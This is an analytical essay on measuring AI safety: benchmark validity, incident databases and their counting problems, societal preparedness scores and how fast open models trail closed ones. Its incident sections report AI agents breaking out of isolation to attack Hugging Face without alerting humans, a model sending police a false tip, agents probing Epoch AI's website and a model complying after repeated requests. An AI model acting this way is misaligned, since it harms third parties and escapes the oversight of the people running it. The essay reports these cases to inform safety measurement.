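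Correlation with capability is not enough to decide which safety benchmarks to use. More capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, and Ren and colleagues accept that some safety problems will shrink as models improve. Real protection should also grow with capability over the years if companies respond to danger. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, since random scores would also have one. A more useful check is to weaken a model's safeguards without changing its abilities. An indicator of protection should then fall sharply, and if it barely changes, it is measuring something else.

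### Later tests of safety benchmarks

More recent benchmarks seem less closely tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose dangerous tools, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. *PropensityBench* used the Arena to measure capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined it as an alignment benchmark, which lends some support to their complaint about labels.

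*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents on up to 22 models. Three of them covered enough models to compare, and they ranked the same 18 models differently. Such findings can change a lot with the number of models compared. Two of the benchmarks appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18.

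One of the four, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an agent's behaviour was safe. Its headline score, *F*<sub>1</sub>, combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe cases that get a warning. If a fraction *p* of cases are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In the audit, that score is 0.690, which implies that about 53 per cent of the cases are unsafe. Five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe behaviour from unsafe to some extent.

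Merging such tests can hide what each one measures. *SSP-Bench* (2026) examined a safety score that combined nine tests. Models that firmly refused harmful requests did well on the refusal tests, and one family scored 98 to 99 per cent on a separate refusal benchmark. But the same models scored only about 42 per cent on a content moderation test, because they had written so little that the moderation software had nothing to flag, and so refusing lowered their average. *SSP-Bench* recommends reporting the two kinds of test separately, as reviewers of the Sustainable Society Index had chosen to do with conflicting indicators.

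The later work shows that dashboard builders can find safety tests that don't simply track capability, but which model looks safest may depend on the test they choose.

### Pressure on a ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rankings, and India's government publicly aimed for the top 50.

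In 2017 China was about to fall from 78th to 85th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, while the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, found that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's position. Staff considered changes of method, such as adding Hong Kong's data to China's, and then altered several of China's data points. China stayed 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role. WilmerHale also found that irregular changes to Saudi Arabia's data in 2019 had helped the country overtake Jordan as the most improved. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

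Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and has no overall ranking. The Bank scores regulations, public services and practical efficiency separately. It consults experts and surveys businesses, and it publishes detailed data and methods so that outsiders can reproduce the scores. Anyone can still average the three scores and rank countries by the result, but the Bank's managers no longer have an official ranking to protect.

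AI scores invite similar pressure, partly by design. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That can help if companies respond by improving their safeguards, but they can also lobby the graders or train their models to score well on the tests.

Small changes matter most where scores are close. If five experts grade a domain and one raises a company's grade by one step (0.3), the overall score rises by 0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01, which equals the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute gives it a C in one part of its report and a C+ in another. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which protects its experts from pressure but hides how much they disagree. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would show the disagreement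 and still protect the experts.

Automated tests make it harder for companies to lobby a grader but easier to train their models for the test. Four of the five tests in the Artificial Analysis index are public, so a company could train its model to refuse those particular requests. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this. People still decide what to test, and Artificial Analysis chose its first set of harms with advice from industry partners, some of which make AI models. Artificial Analysis could limit their influence by publishing the changes they request to the tests and how each would have altered the scores.

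## Counting AI incidents as a measure of harm

Safety tests measure how a model responds to requests that testers have written. To track how AI affects people outside those tests, dashboard builders mostly use public records of incidents. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The incident totals in both are growing quickly, but they depend on what journalists cover as well as on how much harm AI causes.

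### What each database counts

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a news article, court filing or other public document, and its editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system was involved in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The system need not be the main cause, but the event counts only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A laboratory demonstration of a flaw counts only as an "issue". Later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings about the same event are added to the existing record, so the AIID has more reports than incidents. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the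 AI Incident Database* (2024).

The OECD monitors AI incidents automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Software merges entries that seem to describe the same event, but it adds new articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a long-running story can be counted again each time it returns to the news. For example, the monitor has an entry dated 2 December 2026 for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, agreed in 2025.

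Counting hazards inflates the total further. Of 17 entries from the first two days of December 2026, eight were incidents and nine were hazards. Seven of the hazards were warnings from officials or public figures, including Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction. Only one of the nine, a failed cyberattack on two Greek ministries, was a near miss in the ordinary sense.

### Totals and trends in 2026

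The AIID numbers its incidents in the order in which editors add them, which makes its growth easy to follow.

| Period | Incident numbers | New incidents |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

The first four rows are based on Atherton's (2025) *AI Incident Roundup* and the February and August 2026 editions of that series. The last row covers three and a half months and uses the latest number on the AI Incident Database in mid-November.

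These are the dates when incidents were added, and many happened much earlier. Of the first 122 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026, only about a third happened in those months. At least 15 of the 148 in that batch concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton had searched its local press for older cases. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

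Sorting incidents by the year they happened avoids this problem but undercounts the latest year, because editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes. Sorted this way, the AIID had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index.

The OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 when its newest entry was dated 10 November. That is an increase of nearly 30 a day. The total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. Merging duplicates or reclassifying events could explain the drop. Because the total changes in both directions, a dashboard that uses it should include the date it was retrieved.

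### When incidents double and use quadruples

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show the rate of incidents per task, because the number of tasks also changes. In an invented example, people use AI for four times as many tasks in the second year, partly because there are more users and partly because each one uses it more.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 400 million |
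| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Incidents per 10,000 users | 1 | 1 |

If the incidents are equally severe, harm per task has halved, harm per user is unchanged and total harm has doubled. A hospital deciding whether to let AI do a job needs the rate per task. A user who wants to know their chance of being harmed in a year needs the rate per user. A government deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs the total, because each investigator can handle only so many cases, however often AI works properly. The total is therefore the right figure to set beside a measure of protection.

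Rates per use are also misleading when the victims aren't users. Someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam may never have used AI, and millions of other people's harmless use doesn't reduce that loss. For such crimes, a dashboard should divide the number of incidents by the population.

Aviation has a well-established denominator for measuring safety, the passenger mile. The AI Incident Database, which took aviation as one of its models, notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. If passengers had flown nine times as many miles by the end of that period, total deaths would have fallen only ninefold. AI has no agreed equivalent of the passenger mile, and companies publish few of the usage figures needed to create one.

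The OECD divides its count of AI incidents by the number of AI events in the news. It says that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, while a talk about the same monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, found the share stable. Neither finding shows how safe AI is, because the share also depends on how much other AI news is published. If newspapers printed twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share of incidents would fall without AI becoming any safer.

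Reporting changes as well. The number of recorded incidents is

$$N = U \times h \times q$$

where *U* is use, *h* is the number of incidents per use and *q* is the share of incidents that reach the database. Suppose *N* doubles while *U* quadruples, as in the table. If *q* halved because journalists lost interest in ordinary scams, harm per use did not improve at all and total harm quadrupled. If *q* doubled because editors searched harder, total harm stayed the same. Nobody knows *q* for AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides coverage into 14 themes and finds that some get a shrinking share of attention, which may say little about how common those harms are.

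### Severity and near misses

Each incident in the AIID counts once, whatever its size. A name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona and a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system each count as one incident. A Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people counts the same as a scam against one Florida couple whose puppy was missing.

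The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposes grades of severity. A serious incident leads to, for example, a death or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a community or society and tests or exceeds its capacity to cope. Because it takes capacity to cope into account, the definition of a disaster is close to the idea of a safety margin. The same cyberattack could be a disaster in a town with one hospital and a serious incident in a city with ten.

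Rating thousands of incidents by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers at MIT use language models to rate those in the AI Incident Database (AIID) on 13 kinds of harm. Their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Combining the ratings into one severity score would require weights, such as how many frauds equal a death. The dispute over the Human Development Index shows that weights hidden inside an index can imply very bad trade-offs. A dashboard can instead show deaths, money lost and people affected separately.

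Near misses could make up for some of the shortage of severe cases, since they are usually more common than disasters and can have the same causes. But the AIID's definition of near harm usually excludes events where a built-in safeguard worked. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, while one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. This is sensible for a database of harm, but measuring a safety margin also requires knowing how often the last safeguard was the only one that worked. Usually only the company running the system has that information.

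### Incidents that surface months later

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam. CBS News reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. The police put the delay at two months and called it unacceptable. Anthropic's October report on unintended actions by its models described this case and others on real websites, some run by government agencies.

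A count at the end of September would have missed this incident, which happened in July. Delay matters more when harm is growing. If incidents double every six months and all take 81 days to surface, the latest count will be about a quarter too low.

Some incidents become known sooner because the victim notices them. In late October 2026, AI agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website, and Epoch AI published an account by mid-November. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, had no reason to suspect that the tip they received came from an AI model, so detection depended on Anthropic checking its own records.

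A dashboard builder could correct recent figures using the AIID's chart of reporting lag, listed among its *Apps and Summaries*. If only half of a month's incidents usually appear within three months, 40 known cases at that point suggest an eventual total of about 80. This correction doesn't account for incidents that nobody ever reports.

### Catastrophes with no past record

Incident counts are least informative about the worst risks. Suppose there has been no AI disaster in four years. Even if the chance of one had been 50 per cent every year, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of getting through all four without one. The record therefore rules out very little, and it comes from models much weaker than the models that will follow.

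In its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), The Future Society hopes that incident monitoring will supply the evidence for setting and enforcing "red lines", or limits on unacceptable AI uses and behaviour. That is realistic for fraud, but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

Studying one alarming case closely can be more useful than adding it to a total. Globaïa's *The Risks* describes an internal OpenAI test in which roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers who read the agents' records found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none did. All of this would count as one incident in a yearly total. The investigation showed how the isolation failed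 and that agents could not be relied on to report one another. A company can act on both findings before anything worse happens.

### Press coverage and compulsory reporting

A database built on public sources needs no legal powers, and it can include events that companies would rather hide. But Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent cases from wealthy countries, famous companies and the English-language press, and to underrepresent those inside private organisations, so a lack of records for a country is not evidence of safety there.

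Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. In the United States, aircraft operators must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash or certain serious incidents. Pilots and controllers can also report near misses voluntarily to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The legal duty makes the count of accidents nearly complete, and the protection from punishment encourages people to admit mistakes that nobody else saw.

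CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a similar mixture for AI, with mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public and journalists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, and notes that there was still no generally agreed definition as of July 2025.

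Lawmakers have begun by requiring reports of severe incidents. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It generally requires serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to be reported within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. It also requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours.

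These deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident, so they can shorten the time it spends deciding whether to tell anyone, but not the time it takes to notice. The false tip in Philadelphia would probably have fallen below the thresholds anyway, since it injured nobody and ended up as spam. A dashboard will therefore need compulsory reports for severe harm and press reports for the rest. Builders should plot them as separate lines, because the count will jump in the first year of a reporting law even if AI causes no more harm than before.

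### Globaïa's observatory and its spending ratio

Globaïa, the nonprofit that made the interactive guide to planetary boundaries, also runs *Faster Than Oversight*, a public website about AI. The site shows incidents and safety spending beside curves of AI capability, which makes it one of the closest existing things to a paired dashboard.

Globaïa's incident chart is easy to misread because it measures the variety of recorded failures, not their frequency. The bars show 148 incidents, which Globaïa says are a curated sample, with one example of each kind of failure per year. Globaïa lists 53 kinds, so no bar can exceed 53. If voice-cloning scams became ten times as common, the bar would not grow. An October 2026 version of the site also described more than 14,000 OECD entries as "real-world harms", although the OECD's total includes hazards.

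The best-known figure on the site is probably the ratio of spending on capability to spending on safety, which Globaïa put at about 700:1 to 1,400:1 in December 2026. The lower ratio uses private investment in AI in 2025 as capability spending, and the upper ratio adds all capital spending by the largest technology companies. The capability figures come from Stanford's AI Index and company filings, while the safety figure is Globaïa's own estimate.

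The two ends of the range therefore reflect different definitions of capability. Hypothetical amounts chosen to reproduce the range show what happens when the safety estimate also varies.

| Safety spending | Ratio with $350 billion of private investment | Ratio with $350 billion of capital spending added |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 700:1 | 1,400:1 |
| $1 billion | 350:1 | 700:1 |
| $1.75 billion | 200:1 | 400:1 |

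Doubling the estimate of safety spending halves the ratio, so the least certain number affects the result as much as the best documented one. In October, Globaïa gave a range of 200:1 to 1,200:1 and said it depended partly on whether companies' own safety teams counted. Spending can't have changed enough in two months to raise the lower end from 200 to 700, so the method must have changed.

The capability side is also too broad. Capital spending by the largest technology companies includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The total may include some money twice, once when investors give it to an AI company and again when a cloud provider uses that company's payments to build data centres. Those data centres also run safety research. Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent of research computing for safety implies a ratio of about 16:1 within its own research, which is a narrower measure but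 far below 700:1.

Even the lowest of these ratios is large, so the world very likely spends much more on making AI capable than on making it safe. But the ratios don't show whether safety spending is sufficient, because a cheap safeguard can protect people better than an expensive one.

Globaïa updates its two fastest-moving capability series automatically each month and the others only periodically. It prints a date on each chart, and readers need to check these dates before comparing this month's data on models with last year's data on spending.

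## Measuring how well a society is prepared

Incident records show how much damage AI has already done. A government that wants to know whether its hospitals and computer networks could withstand something worse has to measure its defences before the damage occurs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such defences adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. For example, if banks phone customers back before large transfers, people lose less money to voice cloning even if criminals use it just as much.

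In 2025, Milan Gandhi, Peter Cihon, Owen Larter and Rebecca Anselmetti published the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, an attempt to measure these defences country by country.

### Vulnerability, coping and adaptation

The framework sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers standing conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poverty or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the people and systems that respond immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce a risk over years, such as training more security specialists.

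Gandhi and colleagues built a prototype covering two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and filled it with public data on Australia. The table gives one indicator for each group and risk.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Businesses with 10 or more staff that had a cyber incident: 30.5% (OECD average 19.5%) | Hospital beds per 1,000 people: 2.5 (OECD average 4.6) |
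| Coping capacity | Software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, a proxy for security staff: 1.8 million (19th in the world) | Health supply chains, including stockpiles of medicines: 61.1 out of 100 (15th) |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met required security practices: 15% | Oversight of research that could be misused: 50 out of 100 (2nd) |

Some of these indicators are weak proxies. The number of people who write code on GitHub, for example, is a poor measure of cyber defence skills, because most of them have never defended a hospital network. Whether a high value counts as good or bad also needs care. About 97 per cent of Australians use the internet, which most development indices would count as progress but is counted here as vulnerability.

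The groups also overlap. Hospital beds count towards vulnerability, but doctors also need them to cope with an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a society would suffer if it made no meaningful response. This would have separated the two groups, but they decided it would be too hard to apply. The overlap matters little while the indicators stay separate, but a total score could count hospital capacity twice.

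The prototype covered only dangers from people misusing AI. It left out the risk of losing control of AI systems because researchers had not yet defined that risk clearly enough to assess how well a society could deal with it.

### Australia without a total score

Gandhi and colleagues did not give Australia a total score or a label such as "high readiness". They were mainly trying to find out whether the data existed. Much of it was out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index that published useful figures for its components. They also had no baseline, because they had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected the same figures for other countries.

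Many of their sources were themselves rankings, which can't fill this gap. Australia's score of 50 for overseeing research that could be misused was the second highest in the world, yet the country did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen it first. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, "role-modelling", in the same year that only 15 per cent of government bodies met the practices required of them. The 15 per cent figure is more useful than the ranking because officials know what the other 85 per cent have to do.

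Even a comparison with the average doesn't show how much capacity is enough. Suppose a city of two million people has as many hospital beds per person as Australia, which gives it 5,000, and 10 per cent are free on a normal day. A chemical attack that put 800 people in hospital would leave it 300 beds short. A city of the same size with the OECD average would have 920 free beds and could manage. An attack that put 2,000 people in hospital would overwhelm both cities, even though the second has an average number of beds.

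To set a baseline, someone therefore has to choose an attack scenario that a country should be able to survive, then work out the beds, staff and medicines it would need. Choosing the scenario is as much a political decision as a technical one, like deciding where to set a planetary boundary. Until someone does, the framework can identify weaknesses but can't give a safety margin. Its most definite findings about Australia are that the country could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of dangerous materials, its government's security practices and its cyber workforce.

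National figures can also miss risks that originate abroad. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and media, costing over A$1 billion. None of the prototype's indicators measures dependence on a single foreign supplier.

### Companies that deploy AI agents

In an August 2026 extension, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues assess companies instead of countries. They argue that companies that put AI agents into other people's workplaces partly determine how vulnerable a society is. They drew up 16 indicators, mostly by sorting the high-priority practices in a University of California, Berkeley guide to managing risks from agents.

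| Group | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 4 | How widely customers use the agents, how much agents may do without approval |
| Coping capacity | 4 | Ways to halt an agent, logs of its actions, repair of harm |
| Adaptive capacity | 8 | Outside testing, public incident reports, defensive tools for others |

They tried the method on Microsoft, partly because it publishes so much about its AI policies that any gaps would be informative. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read every match and kept 142 excerpts that fitted an indicator. Like the trial on Australia, this produced a profile but no total score.

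Microsoft's documents were strongest where safety also helps sell products, such as verifying agents' identities, testing their capabilities and providing security software. They were weak on commitments that could cost the company money, including emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed by agents and public reporting of incidents. Microsoft also promoted "digital workers" that need less and less supervision, which Simons and colleagues count as increasing society's vulnerability.

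The number of matches is a poor guide to how much protection a company provides. Repairing harm had 15 matches, one of the highest totals, but the documents mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing a security problem and made no commitment to the people affected. Risk thresholds had 25, yet Microsoft did not rule out deploying a model that reached its critical level, which includes automating all AI research, and promised only further review and safeguards. Simons and colleagues suggest that future scorecards could show the percentage of recommended actions that a company covers. Such a scorecard would need to exclude actions that a company merely mentions.

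Different readers may also judge the same text differently. Simons and colleagues write that Microsoft's documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but their table of evidence lists software that detects and stops risky actions by agents. They may have meant a commitment to shut agents down in an emergency, a stricter test. They recommend checking whether independent readers assign the same excerpts to the same indicators, and this should happen before anyone compares companies. The method also uses only public documents, so it can't show whether a company does what it has written, or does more.

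### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

Many of the Australian figures on biological risk came from the Global Health Security Index, one of the few preparedness scores that a real disaster has tested. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, published it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of Covid-19. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions on topics such as laboratories, emergency plans and political stability. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

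Most early studies that tested the index concluded that it had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) compared 36 OECD members on 15 May 2020 by ranking each on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries and averaging the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, which the index had placed 35th in the world, came first. The rank correlation between preparedness and performance was −0.41, so countries with better index scores tended to do worse.

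The recovery rate, one of the four measures and a quarter of the result, was unusable because it measured little more than record-keeping. New Zealand's recorded rate was 124 per cent, which is impossible, and the United Kingdom's was 0.45 per cent, almost certainly because records were missing. Three of the bottom four countries had recorded rates below 1 per cent, though they would probably have ranked low anyway because they also had many deaths per head.

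Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with their Covid-19 deaths up to 1 July 2020. On its own, a higher score was associated with more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.31). In a model that also included the share of people aged 65 and over, each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths, and the score had no detectable effect. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries tend to have a larger share of older people, who were more likely to die of Covid-19.

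They also tested whether better-prepared countries found their first case sooner. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported a case linked to China. With Nepal excluded as an outlier, the risk that infected travellers would arrive from China explained about 63 per cent of the variation in how soon these countries found their first case, and adding the preparedness score explained very little more.

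The correlation between countries' index scores and their deaths per head depended heavily on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's makers would have expected. A virus reaches well-connected countries first, so an early death count partly measures which countries were hit first.

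### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Countries also differ in the share of deaths they record, so better disease surveillance makes a country's record look worse. Suppose a well-prepared country has 1,000 Covid-19 deaths per million people and records 90 per cent of them, while a poorly prepared one has 2,000 and records 10 per cent. The official figures are 900 and 200, so the first country's death rate appears to be more than four times the second's when it is actually half. A recording rate of 10 per cent is plausible, since a study in Zambia found ten times as many deaths as the official count.

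Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They started with estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal years. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at American rates:

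$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the American Covid-19 death rate at age *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the number of people of that age in the country. If two equally large countries each have 20,000 excess deaths, their crude death rates are the same. But if the older country would have had 20,000 deaths at American rates and the younger one only 5,000, their ratios are 1 and 4.

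The correlation between score and excess mortality was 0.11 before the correction for age and −0.39 after it. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, a five-point higher score was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.37), against a world average of 1.79. The United States had the highest score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries still had a lower ratio.

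The result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. For countries with scores below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's.

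Few of those countries have reliable death records, so all three sets of estimates rely on statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two rely too heavily on official Covid-19 deaths and therefore miss deaths in poorly prepared countries. That is plausible, but IHME's model also uses other facts about a country to predict deaths. If some of those facts resemble what the index measures, part of the correlation may come from the model itself. Three of the eight researchers worked at NTI, which helps make the index, although they published the analyses that were unfavorable to it.

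### What the score was measuring

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this uncertainty by limiting its analysis to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The protective relationship therefore also appears outside IHME's estimates.

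But the correlation weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies had higher average scores (58, against 47 for emerging ones) and fewer excess deaths, and this difference between the groups accounted for much of the overall correlation. Smaller groups make any real effect harder to detect, so the index may still have some value among similar countries. But it isn't precise enough to show whether a rich country is better prepared than its neighbour.

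The category scores were more informative than the total. Jang and colleagues found that only two of the six categories, early detection and the "risk environment", were associated with lower mortality in 2021. The risk environment, which includes political stability and government effectiveness, was also the only category whose protective relationship held in Ledesma and colleagues' analysis with the other two sets of estimates. Laboratories and written plans probably help less when a government can't use them effectively.

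A briefing from PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries and territories, but not in islands. Several islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, but being able to do so added little to their scores.

### Testing a capacity score for AI

Validating an AI preparedness score will involve the same difficulties. In Australia, 30.5 per cent of businesses reported cyber incidents, well above the OECD average. Criminals may attack Australian companies more often, or the companies may be better at noticing attacks. If a researcher tested a cybersecurity score against reported incidents, the best-defended countries could again appear to do worst. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how large this effect can be.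 The index had no clear relationship with reported cases 100 days after a country's first case, but a 10 per cent higher score was associated with about 13.5 per cent fewer estimated infections.

Researchers should therefore choose an outcome that doesn't depend on the capacity they are testing. For a cyberattack on hospitals, cancelled operations would be a better measure than reported breaches, because patients notice a cancelled operation whether or not the hospital employs security staff. Researchers should also choose the outcome and the comparison countries before seeing the results. The pandemic studies made reasonable choices but reached opposite conclusions, and a score's makers could easily pick the choices that favour it.

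AI has had no equivalent of a pandemic that tested nearly every country within two years, and such a disaster would be a terrible way to find out whether a preparedness score worked. A government can test parts of its defences sooner with drills. For example, it could warn 100 hospitals about a harmless test flaw and measure how many days they take to repair it. Dashboard builders can compare that time directly with how quickly a threat is likely to arrive.

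### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for such preparations an adaptation buffer. It begins when the most advanced models gain a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. During this period, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do.

The buffer ends because the cost of a given level of AI capability falls quickly. Toner concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals indefinitely would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would still fail. Governments should use the buffer to strengthen their defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping utilities secure their networks.

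Companies can lengthen a buffer by delaying the release of models that anyone can download. Evaluators can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability before it appears, so that preparations start sooner. If evaluators foresee a capability 4 months before it appears, and it then takes 5 months to spread, defenders have 9 months to prepare.

Toner doesn't claim that this will always be enough. Progress could be so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much more dangerous. The argument also covers only misuse. If a developer loses control of its own model, the time before other people obtain a similar one offers no protection.

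### How far open models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the buffer for cyberattacks by comparing closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

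The two ends of the new range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

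The narrowing is probably real, but the evidence is limited. AISI published results for only two open models, and the old and new ranges overlap. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the short tasks but by more than seven on the network attack. The simulated networks also had no defenders. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already used outside data to estimate a lag of four to eight months for AI in general, but a dashboard should use the lag for the specific ability its readers are worried about.

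When an ability reaches open models, it also becomes cheaper and loses most of its safeguards. AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it complied when the testers repeated the request a few times.

### Why a shorter lag shrinks the margin

Suppose hospitals need six months to install new protection after the best closed models make a new kind of attack possible. If open models lag closed ones by 6 to 10 months, the hospitals finish zero to four months before criminals can use open models for the same attack. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, they finish between one month early and two months late. The shorter lag reduces their margin by two to three months, even though they work just as quickly and have just as many staff.

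The same loss appears if a builder measures protection by the difficulty of the attacks it can stop. If the best closed models can complete attacks that take an expert *F* hours, and this figure doubles every *d* months, open models with a lag of *b* months can complete attacks of

$$F \times 2^{-b/d} \text{ hours}$$

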